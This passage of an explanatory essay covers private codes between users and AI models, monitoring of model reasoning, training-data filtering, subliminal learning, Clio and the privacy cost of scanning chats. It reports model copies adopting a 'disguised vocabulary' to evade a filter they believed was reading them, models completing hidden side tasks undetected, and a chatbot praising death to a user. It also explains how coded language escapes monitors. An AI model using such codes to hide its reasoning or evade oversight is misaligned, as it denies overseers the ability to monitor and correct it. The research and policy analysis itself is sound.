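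The test has a more basic weakness with private vocabulary. A model that rewords "dentist moved to Thursday" will probably write something like "the dental appointment is now on Thursday", which anyone who knows about the meeting will still understand. Rewording removes signals from the parts of a text that don't affect its apparent meaning, but a private code carries its signal in one of the words that matter most to that meaning.

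Researchers have also tried to teach models to hide messages and reasoning. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) found that models learn to pass on a hidden message, or to reason in openly unreadable text, far more easily than they learn to reason in text that looks innocent.

### The jargon of Claude Mythos 5

Two months after the test on Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. It describes a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts, in which the model's reasoning was sometimes impossible to follow. In a few kinds of task, when the reasoning went on for a long time, the model began to use invented jargon, odd punctuation and emoji.

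The most extreme case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, in most attempts that needed long reasoning, the model began in plain English and gradually became harder to understand. The published excerpt consists mostly of hyphens, arrows and skull symbols, with a German curse and a long scream.

Parts of it are still fairly easy to read. The puzzle looks like a version of the solitaire game FreeCell, in which players move cards between columns and can park a few in spare cells. A solitaire player can tell that "9♥-drains-to-10♠-THE-MOMENT-10♠-is-free" means the nine of hearts will go onto the ten of spades as soon as the ten is free. "Celled" seems to mean parked in a cell, "t8" is probably the eighth column, and the skulls appear where a plan has failed. Other passages would take much more work to read, and some may not mean anything definite.

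The jargon resembles the shortened names people settle on in reference games, such as "the ice skater". A model that refers to the same cards hundreds of times has a reason to shorten their names, and only the model needs to understand them. Training that mainly rewards correct answers would do little to stop this. The model usually returned to normal language shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person.

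Text full of skulls would be a strange way to hide something, because the warden in the prisoners' problem would stop such a letter first. Anthropic's other measurements also suggest that the text had become harder to read without becoming more deceptive. In about 2,900 automated investigations, unreadable reasoning was clearly more common in Mythos 5 than in three earlier Claude models. But reasoning that would mislead a reader about the model's answer was about as rare as in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and rarer than in Sonnet 4.6. The training review found no clear sign of unexpected goals.

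None of this proves that unreadable passages are harmless. A monitor that can't follow the reasoning could miss a harmful plan, whether or not the model hid it deliberately. People who are used to seeing gibberish might also be less likely to notice deliberate concealment.

Anthropic reports one episode in which copies of the model tried to conceal what they were doing. Several copies were working on maths problems, and some accidentally shared a folder and files. They began to shut down each other's programs. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and shutting the programs down, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic saw this kind of fight only once, and its monitoring found no sign of long-term schemes to avoid oversight. Still, the copies changed their words because they thought something was reading them,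 and the card-puzzle shorthand shows no sign of that motive.

Unlike the April card, the June card has no section on encoded content. It includes tests of how well the model can control its own reasoning text, which are relevant because anyone using a code has to avoid writing the plain word. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked models to follow rules about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Mythos 5 succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Opus 4.8.

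The institute and Anthropic got different results when they tested what the model could do with this ability. In the institute's tests, Mythos 5 was better than both earlier models at completing a harmful side task without detection, but in Anthropic's tests it was worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks different tasks and monitors probably explain the difference. Both agreed that Mythos 5 was likely to be harder to monitor than recent Opus models.

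### Other models and later reports

A comment in the online discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3 when reasoning?* quotes an earlier finding that, among models that learn to reason through rewards for correct answers, every one tested except Claude often wrote unreadable reasoning. The commenter found the "deranged" look of the text from OpenAI's o3 a little reassuring, because a trained monitor could probably still find the information in it. Anwar and colleagues show a sample from o3 and say it is unclear whether its odd words are harmless or an attempt to encode something.

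Reports on other Claude models are less dramatic than the one on Mythos 5. The review *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses* quotes the model's system card, which reports somewhat more unreadable reasoning than in other recent models. Most of it was highly compressed and hard to follow, rather than completely obscure.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the new model among the most capable the company had tested at controlling its reasoning text and completing hidden side tasks. Anthropic called this "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that testers found the next versions clearer than earlier ones, though clearer answers don't necessarily come from clearer reasoning.

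A model's control over its wording may matter more than jargon. Jargon is easy to notice, and a provider can try to train it away or translate it. A monitor has less to notice when a model can leave out any word on request.

### Whether private codes lead to hidden ones

One argument that private codes make hidden communication more likely is that both need the same ability. To use a private code such as "the dentist", a model has to learn a new meaning for an ordinary word from the conversation and apply it in later messages. It would need to do the same to hide something in plain English. Better memory and training that makes models briefer would both strengthen this ability, and developers have good commercial reasons to want them.

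No one has to plan the concealment, since a nickname that began as a joke can later be used to hide something. In *Despite Instructions* (September 2026), Dineen, Ren and colleagues found that some pairs of AI agents learned through repeated contact to convey information that a monitor missed.

Harmless codes could also make harmful ones harder to detect. The warden could stop every odd letter if only escape plotters wrote them, but he has to let most of them through if all the prisoners write home in family jokes. Similarly, when a provider has millions of users with pet names for things, its monitor will have to treat unusual uses of words as normal.

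The opposing view is that a code between a user and a model differs from steganography and is easier to read. Simmons's prisoners are safe only as long as the warden doesn't know their method, whereas a user and a model normally explain their code where the overseer can see it. In the experiment by Carmeli and colleagues, having the word list mattered more than which model did the reading.

Supporters of this view can add that models have shown little aptitude for private language. GPT-5 kept describing triangles when its human partner offered a suitable nickname. Models struggle to reason in innocent-looking text even when researchers train them to, and two tests found no sign that Claude relied on hidden content to solve maths problems. The parties also can't easily turn a code for meetings into a code for something dangerous without adding new words and establishing their meanings.

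The second view seems stronger for codes like "the dentist", provided that the monitor reads the whole conversation. It is weaker when nobody states the code's meaning. The first view is stronger for monitors that judge one message at a time. Its point about cover holds even if every code is readable, since a provider doesn't have the resources to study them all.

Researchers could learn more by measuring the steganographic gap in long, ordinary chats between users and models, using one outsider that sees only the latest message and another that has the full record up to that point. If the second outsider's gap stayed near zero for months, the main obstacle to reading private codes would be the work of going through the full record. If it grew, the user and model would be developing an understanding that an outsider couldn't get even from a complete transcript. In the shape games, people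 who read every message in order still understood the names less well than the players did, which gives some reason to expect a gap above zero.

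## Filtering conversations before a model is trained on them

Filters on training data determine which conversations a later model learns from. A private code that passes through them could leave a trace in the new model's weights, and that trace would be harder to delete than a chat.

### How a chat becomes training data

Most major chatbots are trained on consumers' conversations by default, Barrett reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). OpenAI trains on conversations from Free, Plus and Pro accounts unless the user opts out, and opting out covers only new conversations. If a user who has opted out gives a reply a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A thumbs up for the email about Thursday could therefore let OpenAI train on the joke about pulling teeth too.

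Google's equivalent setting, Keep Activity, is on by default for adults with personal accounts, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026). If the user turns it off, Google doesn't train on later chats unless the user sends feedback. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* states that feedback includes the last 24 hours of chats. Those chats could include "dentist moved to Thursday" but not the explanation from several weeks earlier.

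Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users opted in. In 2025, it switched to an opt-out system (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the change covers new chats and old ones that the user resumes, and the company won't use deleted chats for future training.

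These terms set out what data the companies may use but don't show how much they actually use. OpenAI and Anthropic say they remove or obscure some personal or sensitive data before training. A tool that blanked out names and addresses would probably not remove a code phrase such as "the dentist".

A chat can also reach a later model through the public web. Google says it uses publicly accessible sources, as well as Gemini chats, to develop its models. Opting out of training does little to keep a chat out of the training data if the user then posts the transcript on a forum. Some of the users who posted symbol messages in 2025 wanted their posts to reach later models. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez describes long manifestos written by these users' AI personas, many explicitly meant to get Spiralism into the next models' training data.

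### What a filter does with a private phrase

Suppose a provider wants to keep chats that encourage suicide out of its training data. A word-list filter, which searches for particular terms, and a classifier, which scores what a text seems to be about, would probably both miss Austin Gordon's last message if they were given it alone, as a live monitor would be. But a classifier that scored the whole chat would also process the weeks of messages in which ChatGPT praised death fairly openly.

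A training filter can read a conversation once, after it has ended, while a live monitor may have to reread it whenever a message arrives. However, a training collection contains hundreds of millions of documents, so developers still look for filters that use little compute.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would stay ignorant of biology relevant to weapons if it was never trained on text about it. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, passed without further review. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then judged the remaining documents for the final stage of training and cleared nearly half of them. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

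The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did as well on general knowledge as a model trained on the unfiltered data, but no better than chance on the harder of two tests of dangerous biology. They also resisted later training meant to teach them the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training.

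In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They compared six kinds of filter, the cheapest of which just counted dangerous names. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on their test documents, but running it on the whole collection would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model they had trained for the job.

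With this filter, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the share of the model's above-chance performance that disappeared was

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

The model did about as well as before on harmless subjects. The result is useful but modest, because two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained.

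Neither study tested text in which harmless words stood for dangerous ones. One of Anthropic's results suggests that good scores on ordinary text might not carry over to coded text. When Chen and colleagues added Sonnet as a second step, the filter stopped working, and the model trained on its output did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspected that the filter failed because real documents were too different from the model-written test documents. Coded chats would probably differ even more.

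A coded document that gets through may do little harm, though, because the code is as hard for the model in training to decipher as it is for the filter. If smugglers call their drug "moonwater" and never explain the word, a model trained on their chats learns how to store moonwater but not what it is. An explanation would give the filter some plain words to detect.

This protection is weaker when the explanation is spread over several documents. The classifier checks each document separately, but the new model learns from all of them and is usually much larger, so it might make a connection that the classifier couldn't.

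Filtering also doesn't control what a user types later. The filtered models in the study by O'Brien and colleagues could answer questions about dangerous biology when the relevant passage was in the context window. A user could similarly explain a code to a model that had never seen it, and a monitor would have to catch that.

### How a preference for owls passed through lists of numbers

Text written by a model can carry traces of that model that are unrelated to the text's meaning, so a filter could miss them even if it decoded every private phrase. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported such traces in 2025 and called the phenomenon subliminal learning.

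*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the main experiment. Researchers told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained another copy, the student, on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers trained to behave badly passed on bad behaviour in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

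Gisler and colleagues found a similar effect in ordinary sentences. A teacher model that favoured dolphins reworded statements, such as one about a software update, and a second model checked that the meaning stayed the same. Student models trained on the results chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a teacher with no favourite. The difference was still 18 points when every sentence insulted dolphins. The effect varied a lot by animal, and for owls it was too small to be sure of.

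Subliminal learning relies on a statistical trace, not a private code. The teacher and student models never agreed on anything, and no sequence of numbers means "owl". The teacher's preference only makes some numbers slightly more likely, much as a bent coin might land heads 51% of the time. It takes about 10,000 tosses to distinguish such a coin reliably from a fair one. By contrast, a private code such as "the dentist" can be explained in one sentence that a person or any capable model can understand.

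### Why the student needs the same starting model

Subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and the student start as the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved that, in this case, a single, small enough training step on the teacher's text moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the text is about. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem.

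Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, work out the direction of that step in a simplified setting. Let $d$ be the change that gave the teacher its trait, and $s$ the student's first step. For small changes, and with enough data,

$$s \approx \eta F d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \cdot d \approx \eta\, d^{\top} F d \ge 0$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $F$ is a table of how strongly each possible change to the model affects its predictions on this kind of text. The last expression reflects how far the teacher's predictions differ from the starting model's, so it can't be negative, and the student's step never points away from the teacher.

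As an invented example, suppose a model has only two weights and the trait raised them by 1 and 2. The first weight has a large effect on number sequences (3) and the second a small one (0.1). The student's weights then move in proportion to 3 × 1 = 3 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Both move in the right direction, but the second hardly moves, so the student needs many more steps to acquire the full trait.

It also needs a lot of data, typically tens of thousands of examples in published demonstrations. In the experiments by Chen, Ding and colleagues, a few hundred were enough when the student was trained on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. Students trained only on the tokens the teacher picked, which are all that saved chats and web pages contain, fell well short even with tens of thousands of examples.

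Blank, Bhatia and colleagues offer an explanation for why the trait rarely passes to a different model in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They found that the teacher's preference acts mostly like one list of numbers added to its internal activity, and that the student learns a similar list. Different models represent the same preference with different lists, so a model gets little use from information about another model's list in that model's text.

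### How robust the effect is, and how to block it

The effect can be fragile. The student models in these experiments were mostly trained with a common method that adds a small set of weights to a model and trains only those. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the chat. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) disputes that the effect depends on training only added weights, because the effect occurred without that method when the teacher was given its trait in a stronger way.

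Developers would like to find and remove the responsible examples. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to the student's preference. The methods worked for some models and animals but not others, and the researchers could not explain why. Ignoring individual tokens usually worked better than dropping whole examples. The most effective method overall compared the teacher with other teachers that had different favourites, which a developer can't easily do without knowing what kind of trait to look for.

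Egan and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't require knowing the trait. They have one teacher write data for several unrelated tasks, train a separate student on each set, and look for a change that is nearly the same in every student. Suppose three students move 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 units towards the trait, and 9, 1 and 5 units towards some skill. The skill has the larger average (5 versus 1), but dividing each average by the variance across students gives 150 for the trait and about 0.5 for the skill, so the trait ranks first.

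When the researchers exaggerated the change they had found, the model began to mention the animal in answers on unrelated topics, which revealed the trait. They could also remove the change with little effect on the model's performance on the tasks. So far they have shown this only for animal preferences in one fairly small model.

Removing every private phrase from chat logs would not remove all traces of the model that wrote the replies. A new model built from the same starting point and trained on the filtered logs might still pick up some of the old model's general tendencies. It would be very unlikely to pick up a nickname this way, because the known effect concerns traits that appear across thousands of examples.

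### One pair's nickname and a vocabulary shared by thousands

A new model could also learn a code by reading it, but one pair's chats would be a tiny part of the training data. In a footnote, Lopez estimated that people had about 15.8 billion chats with GPT-4o between 1 April and 7 August 2025. If one pair had 100 of them, that would be one chat in 158 million. All the other chats and web pages that mention dentists would teach the model that a dentist looks after teeth.

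The rarity of a text matters as well as its share of the training data. Models sometimes memorise an unusual string from relatively few copies, and a persona's signature made of alchemical signs has no common meaning to compete with its private one. A user and AI that posted such a signature under hundreds of comments would therefore be more likely to leave a trace in the model than a pair that used an ordinary word. It is hard to say how many copies would be enough.

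Even if the new model learned the code, the user and the original model would gain very little, since the user can teach the code to any model in one sentence. The more realistic worry is that the new model would repeat something private to a stranger.

But a new model could well learn a vocabulary that many users share, and associate, for example, the sign for fire with the self-awareness of AIs. If 10,000 pairs, the high end of Lopez's guess, each had 100 chats, their million chats would be only about 0.006% of the total, but they would repeat the same themes and signs. Many of the pairs also posted them in public.

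But a vocabulary that common is also easier for people to find. Lopez identified the main symbols by reading Reddit, and a developer could add them to a word list. The hardest case for a filter is probably a phrase of ordinary words that a few hundred people share, which might be common enough for a large model to learn but too rare for anyone to have noticed.

### Lopez's proposal to leave Spiralism out

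Lopez recommends that AI companies remove all Spiralist writing from the training data of future models. The recommendation responds to the most worrying of several possibilities in the post, that personas are deliberately preparing for more capable successors. Such a plan could include getting their ideas into the next generation's training data. The case for removal holds even if the personas have no plan, because a model trained on thousands of texts in which a chatbot awakens and recruits its user may become more likely to continue a chat in that way.

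Chen and colleagues suggest similar filtering for other harmful behaviour. They think models might be less able and less inclined to deceive people if their training data left out documents that encourage AIs to do so, or research papers that describe how an AI could deceive people effectively.

Removing Spiralism from the training data would take fairly little effort and would hardly make a model less useful, but deciding what counts as Spiralism is difficult. A filter that searched for alchemical triangles would also remove pages on the history of chemistry, news reports about the personas, and Lopez's own post. A model trained on none of these might be worse at recognising the pattern when a user began to slip into it. Removing the forums and accounts where the personas posted would be more precise than searching for symbols, and it would still work if the symbols changed, as Raymond Douglas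 expects them to.

Removing Spiralist writing probably wouldn't prevent such personas altogether. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Lopez found almost nothing that fitted the pattern before January 2025, so the first of these personas appeared before there was much Spiralist writing to learn from. If the role-play explanation is right and they came from older fiction and mystical texts, those texts would still be in the training data.

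Lopez also asks companies to leave all discussion of consciousness out of training data, so that a model's statements about its own awareness would be better evidence. That would remove a large part of philosophy, psychology and fiction from a product that people use to study those subjects. Such a filter makes more sense for a separate research model.

A developer could test the narrower proposal as O'Brien and colleagues tested theirs, by training two models that differ only in whether their data included the Spiralist posts. Researchers could then give both models the prompts that people share to awaken a persona. If the prompts worked equally well on both, the posts would not be the reason they work.

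## The privacy cost of looking for private codes

A teenager called Carmen broke up with her boyfriend during a school trip and wanted her friends to know how she felt. But her mother, who tended to overreact, could see her Facebook posts. Carmen decided not to post lyrics from a sad song she had been listening to and posted lines from "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life" instead. Her mother replied that Carmen seemed happy. Her closest friends knew the song from a Monty Python film, where it appears when the characters are about to be killed. They got in touch at once to ask how she really was.

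The story comes from *Social Steganography* (2010), a Connected Learning Alliance post by danah boyd, who studies teenagers' lives online. In *For Privacy, Teens Use Encoded Messages Online*, an extract from one of her books, boyd writes that she and Alice Marwick used the term "social steganography" for hiding a message in plain sight by relying on knowledge only some readers share. She told Reason, in *How Kids Find Online Privacy* (2014), that this was the most common way teenagers found privacy. They leave a post open to everyone but limit who can understand it.

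Carmen was close to her mother and felt she had nothing to hide from her. She only wanted to avoid a panic. Privacy settings often don't help, because parents can insist on access. Polari speakers had far more at stake, but they also had to talk where the wrong people could hear them. Someone whose partner reads their phone has a similar problem. These people usually want to keep their meaning from someone nearby, and they may not have thought about the provider at all.

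Decoding users' private words can hurt those users. A monitor that kept a glossary of the words would record in plain language what the users had avoided writing. If a partner, an employer or a hacker got hold of the glossary, the code would no longer protect the users.

Carmen's trick would also work less well on a monitor than it did on her mother. Current language models are trained on text about the film, so a monitor could guess that the lyric was not cheerful, although it would have no information about the boyfriend. References to a shared culture hide little from a model trained on that culture. A private joke hides more, unless somebody explains it in a chat.

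### How long providers keep chats, and who can read them

When a consumer deletes a chat with Claude, it disappears from their history immediately and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. If the user has allowed training on their chats, Anthropic may keep the data for up to five years in a form that doesn't identify them. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A false alarm about "the dentist" could therefore keep an innocent chat in storage much longer than its author expected.

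Some business customers used to have zero data retention, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts and replies. Since the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic has by default stored them for 30 days when these customers use its most capable models. Employees ordinarily can't read the stored text, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). A small group of approved reviewers can open it if, for example, automated systems flag it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each time they do.

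OpenAI also uses software to flag messages before people review them. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff look at a flagged message together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

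Governments can also request user data from the company. Under its policy for officials, OpenAI (2025) discloses user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Officials could presumably ask for a monitor's notes on what a user's private words mean.

Reports to the police are no longer rare. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether it refers one flagged user in ten or one in 10,000. The total also doesn't show how many of the reports were justified. Anthropic reports users too. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a woman in Florida who faces a felony charge after she told Claude about violent ideas.

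### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic has a tool that lets analysts learn from conversations without reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works. (Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights.)

First, a model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted help with, while leaving out private details. For the chat about the Monday meeting, the answer might be "rescheduling a work meeting". A second model turns each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings get similar vectors.

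Clio then sorts the vectors into groups with a method called k-means. The program starts with a chosen number of provisional centres and assigns each conversation $i$ to the nearest one:

$$g(i) = \arg\min_{j} \lVert e_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $e_i$ is the conversation's vector, $\mu_j$ is the centre of group $j$, and the minimised expression is the squared distance between them. The program then moves each centre to the average of the vectors in its group and reassigns the conversations, repeating both steps until the groups stop changing.

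Another model then uses a sample from each group to write a title and a short summary, again without private details. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes summaries that still contain private information. Finally, Clio arranges the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can browse from "writing assistance" down to "assistance writing a dark comedy".

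Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 made-up chats whose topics they already knew. It categorized 94% of them correctly, compared with 5% from guessing. They also checked its output for 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the groups that analysts would see. However, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested their own copy of Clio in *CLIOPATRA* and found that someone who planted conversations in the data could sometimes learn another user's medical history from the summaries.

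Clio would almost certainly miss a code that only one user and one model share. The chat about "the dentist" joins a large group of ordinary chats, whether the first model files it under work meetings or dental appointments. Suppose the group has 2,000 chats and the model that summarizes it reads 50. The coded chat then has a 2.5% chance of being read, and even then the summary describes what the 50 have in common. If the chat is so unusual that it forms its own group, Clio discards the group for being too small.

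Clio is not supposed to pick out one couple's private joke, because a tool that did would not protect their privacy. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can misinterpret slang and is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results back to accounts. This has worked well against groups. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed coordinated abuse. A vocabulary shared by thousands of users, like the alchemical signs of 2025, should stand out in the same way. Even without those protections, a code used by only one pair wouldn't stand out, because k-means assigns every chat to a group and will usually put an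 unusual one in with its nearest neighbours.

### A million people flagged by mistake

To find a code used by only one user and one model, a provider would have to examine conversations one by one, but almost everyone whose conversations it examined would be harmless.

Take a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, about as many as OpenAI reported in September 2026. Suppose, with invented rates, that one user in 100,000 is hiding serious harm behind a private code, which makes 12,000 people. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It then flags 10,800 people correctly and about 1.2 million by mistake. The share of flags that are right is

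$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{0.00001 \times 0.9}{0.00001 \times 0.9 + 0.99999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.009$$

where $p$ is the share of users who are hiding serious harm, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. Fewer than 1% of the people flagged have done anything wrong. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of them, one week's flags would keep about 2,500 people busy full time.

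A false alarm rate of 0.1% per person is also optimistic. If the rate were 0.1% per conversation instead, and each user had ten harmless conversations a week, the detector would flag about 12 million people a week, assuming its mistakes were independent. For half the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless users. Such a low rate is hard to verify, because a test on 300 harmless conversations with no false alarms would rule out only rates above about 1%.

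The result is very different if the provider examines only accounts it already has some reason to suspect. Suppose it has identified 100,000 such accounts from relatives' warnings, police inquiries or openly threatening messages, and that one in 100 of them is hiding serious harm. The same detector then flags 900 people correctly and 99 by mistake.

Checking every flag a second time also helps a great deal in theory. The last row of the table shows the results if a second detector, as accurate as the first but with unrelated mistakes, examines everyone the first one flagged.

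| Who the provider examines | People flagged | Share of flags that are right | Harmful users missed, out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1.21 million | 0.9% | 1,200 |
| Suspicious accounts only | 999 | 90% | 11,100 |
| All users, with a second check | 10,900 | 89% | 2,300 |

Examining only suspicious accounts spares nearly everyone, but it misses more than nine in ten of the people hiding serious harm. Of the 100,000 people who come under suspicion, 99,000 are harmless, even if the detector then clears most of them. The second check would not fully combine the advantages of both approaches, because its mistakes would be related to those of the first. A novel about smuggling that fools one language model will often fool another. The second check could do better with more context, such as the whole conversation instead of one message.

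The false alarms that Tamkin and colleagues found in Anthropic's classifiers suggest who would be among the 1.2 million. The classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a job application, perhaps because a CV contains so much personal information. They also flagged programmers who asked about computer security and Dungeons & Dragons players who asked about a creature's strength in combat.

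### Dialects that detectors misjudge

The example also assumes that the detector is equally likely to be wrong about anyone, which is probably false. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues studied classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled for offensiveness. These classifiers were up to twice as likely to classify a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English or came from someone who identified as African American. The bias came partly from the labels. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect.

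Rebecca Dorn and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with slurs that gay and transgender people have reclaimed. The five language models they tested were most likely to misread texts that seemed to come from members of the group the slur targets. People who use these words among themselves are in some ways the successors of the men who spoke Polari.

Both studies concern offensive language, and newer models may be fairer. But a detector for private codes could easily have a worse version of the problem, because it looks for words used in unusual ways. What counts as unusual depends on the text it was trained on, so a dialect that is rare in that text will seem to contain many hidden meanings. If 5% of the 1.2 billion users spoke such a dialect and the detector wrongly flagged them at twice the usual rate, it would flag 120,000 of them each week instead of 60,000.

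Before using a detector, a provider could compare its false alarm rates on harmless conversations in different dialects, because an average over all users would hide the difference.

### The case for a duty to act

The strongest argument for looking anyway is that a provider may be the only one able to prevent a death. Police say an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

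O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained the decision in a letter to a Canadian minister. Software had detected the account and a person had reviewed it, but the company had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules then required for a report. OpenAI has since relaxed those rules, because someone who is planning violence may never mention the target, the method or the time to ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account under the new rules. The company discovered the suspect's second account only after her name became public.

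This is a strong argument for reporting threats, but a weaker one for decoding private language. OpenAI had found the account without breaking any code, but then made the wrong decision about what to do next. Similarly, in the companion chats about suicide, the users or the models had often spoken fairly plainly before the last message.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law school, argues that providers should have to tell the police about clear threats, and that an independent body of experts should decide the difficult cases. The expert body would matter more for private codes, because a threat in code is hardly ever clear and nearly all such cases would go to it. The experts would at least have no product to protect, whereas a company may report too little to avoid upsetting its users, or too much to avoid being blamed for the next shooting.

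Supporters of a duty can also point out that a provider, unlike a postal service, takes part in the conversation through its model, which may be helping with the plan. A shop assistant who helped a customer choose a weapon, and understood from the customer's hints what it was for, could not reasonably claim that the conversation was private.

Civil-liberties advocates can reply that many people use a chat model more like a diary than a shop. They write down anger they will never act on, or try out a thought to see whether they believe it. If they expect the company to look for hidden meanings, some will stop, including people in distress who might have accepted help. The Florida case will probably worry them, whatever the court decides. Scanning is also hard to confine to its original purpose. A detector used to find coded threats could later be used to find coded political dissent, and users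 would not be able to see the change.

### The European dispute over scanning messages

The European Union has been arguing about the privacy cost of scanning messages since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a child sexual abuse law that opponents call Chat Control. The proposal covers services that carry messages between people, so it probably doesn't apply to most chats with a model, but the arguments are much the same.

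The original proposal would have covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026) reports that the European Parliament voted in July 2026 to exclude these messages from a temporary voluntary scanning scheme. Two weeks later, Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that the EU had extended the scheme.

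The permanent law is still under negotiation. The main disagreement resembles the choice between the first two rows of the table. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reports that the member states' governments want to let services choose to scan all users, while Parliament wants to require them to scan users under suspicion. A round of talks at the end of September ended without agreement on private chats, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026).

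By late November, the negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content from the permanent law too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They had not settled whether a judge must approve scanning, or whether services may look for new images and for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. Detecting grooming is the most like searching for private codes, because software has to interpret what people mean, whereas it can find known images by comparing them with a list.

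Patrick Breyer reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that almost 600 security and privacy scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Breyer campaigns against the law. The governments' representatives were due to discuss their negotiating position on 2 December, and the next talks with Parliament are scheduled for 8 December 2026.

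The European Court of Human Rights has already set some limits. In 2017, Russia's security service ordered the messaging app Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism-related activity. Telegram refused, saying it could not do so without weakening encryption for everyone. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a case brought by a Telegram user, the court agreed that the order could not be limited to six people. It ruled that the Russian law violated the right to private life and correspondence by requiring decryption and by making services store all users' messages for the authorities. Russia had left the Council of Europe in 2022 and is unlikely to comply, but the court's reasoning still matters for the remaining 46 member countries.

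The judgment restrains governments and does not stop a company from reading chats it receives in readable form. It would be relevant if a government made AI providers store every conversation in case it contained a code, or made them open up an encrypted service. It also shows that a search aimed at a few suspects stays narrow only if the provider can examine their chats without exposing everyone else's.

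### Designs that limit who sees what

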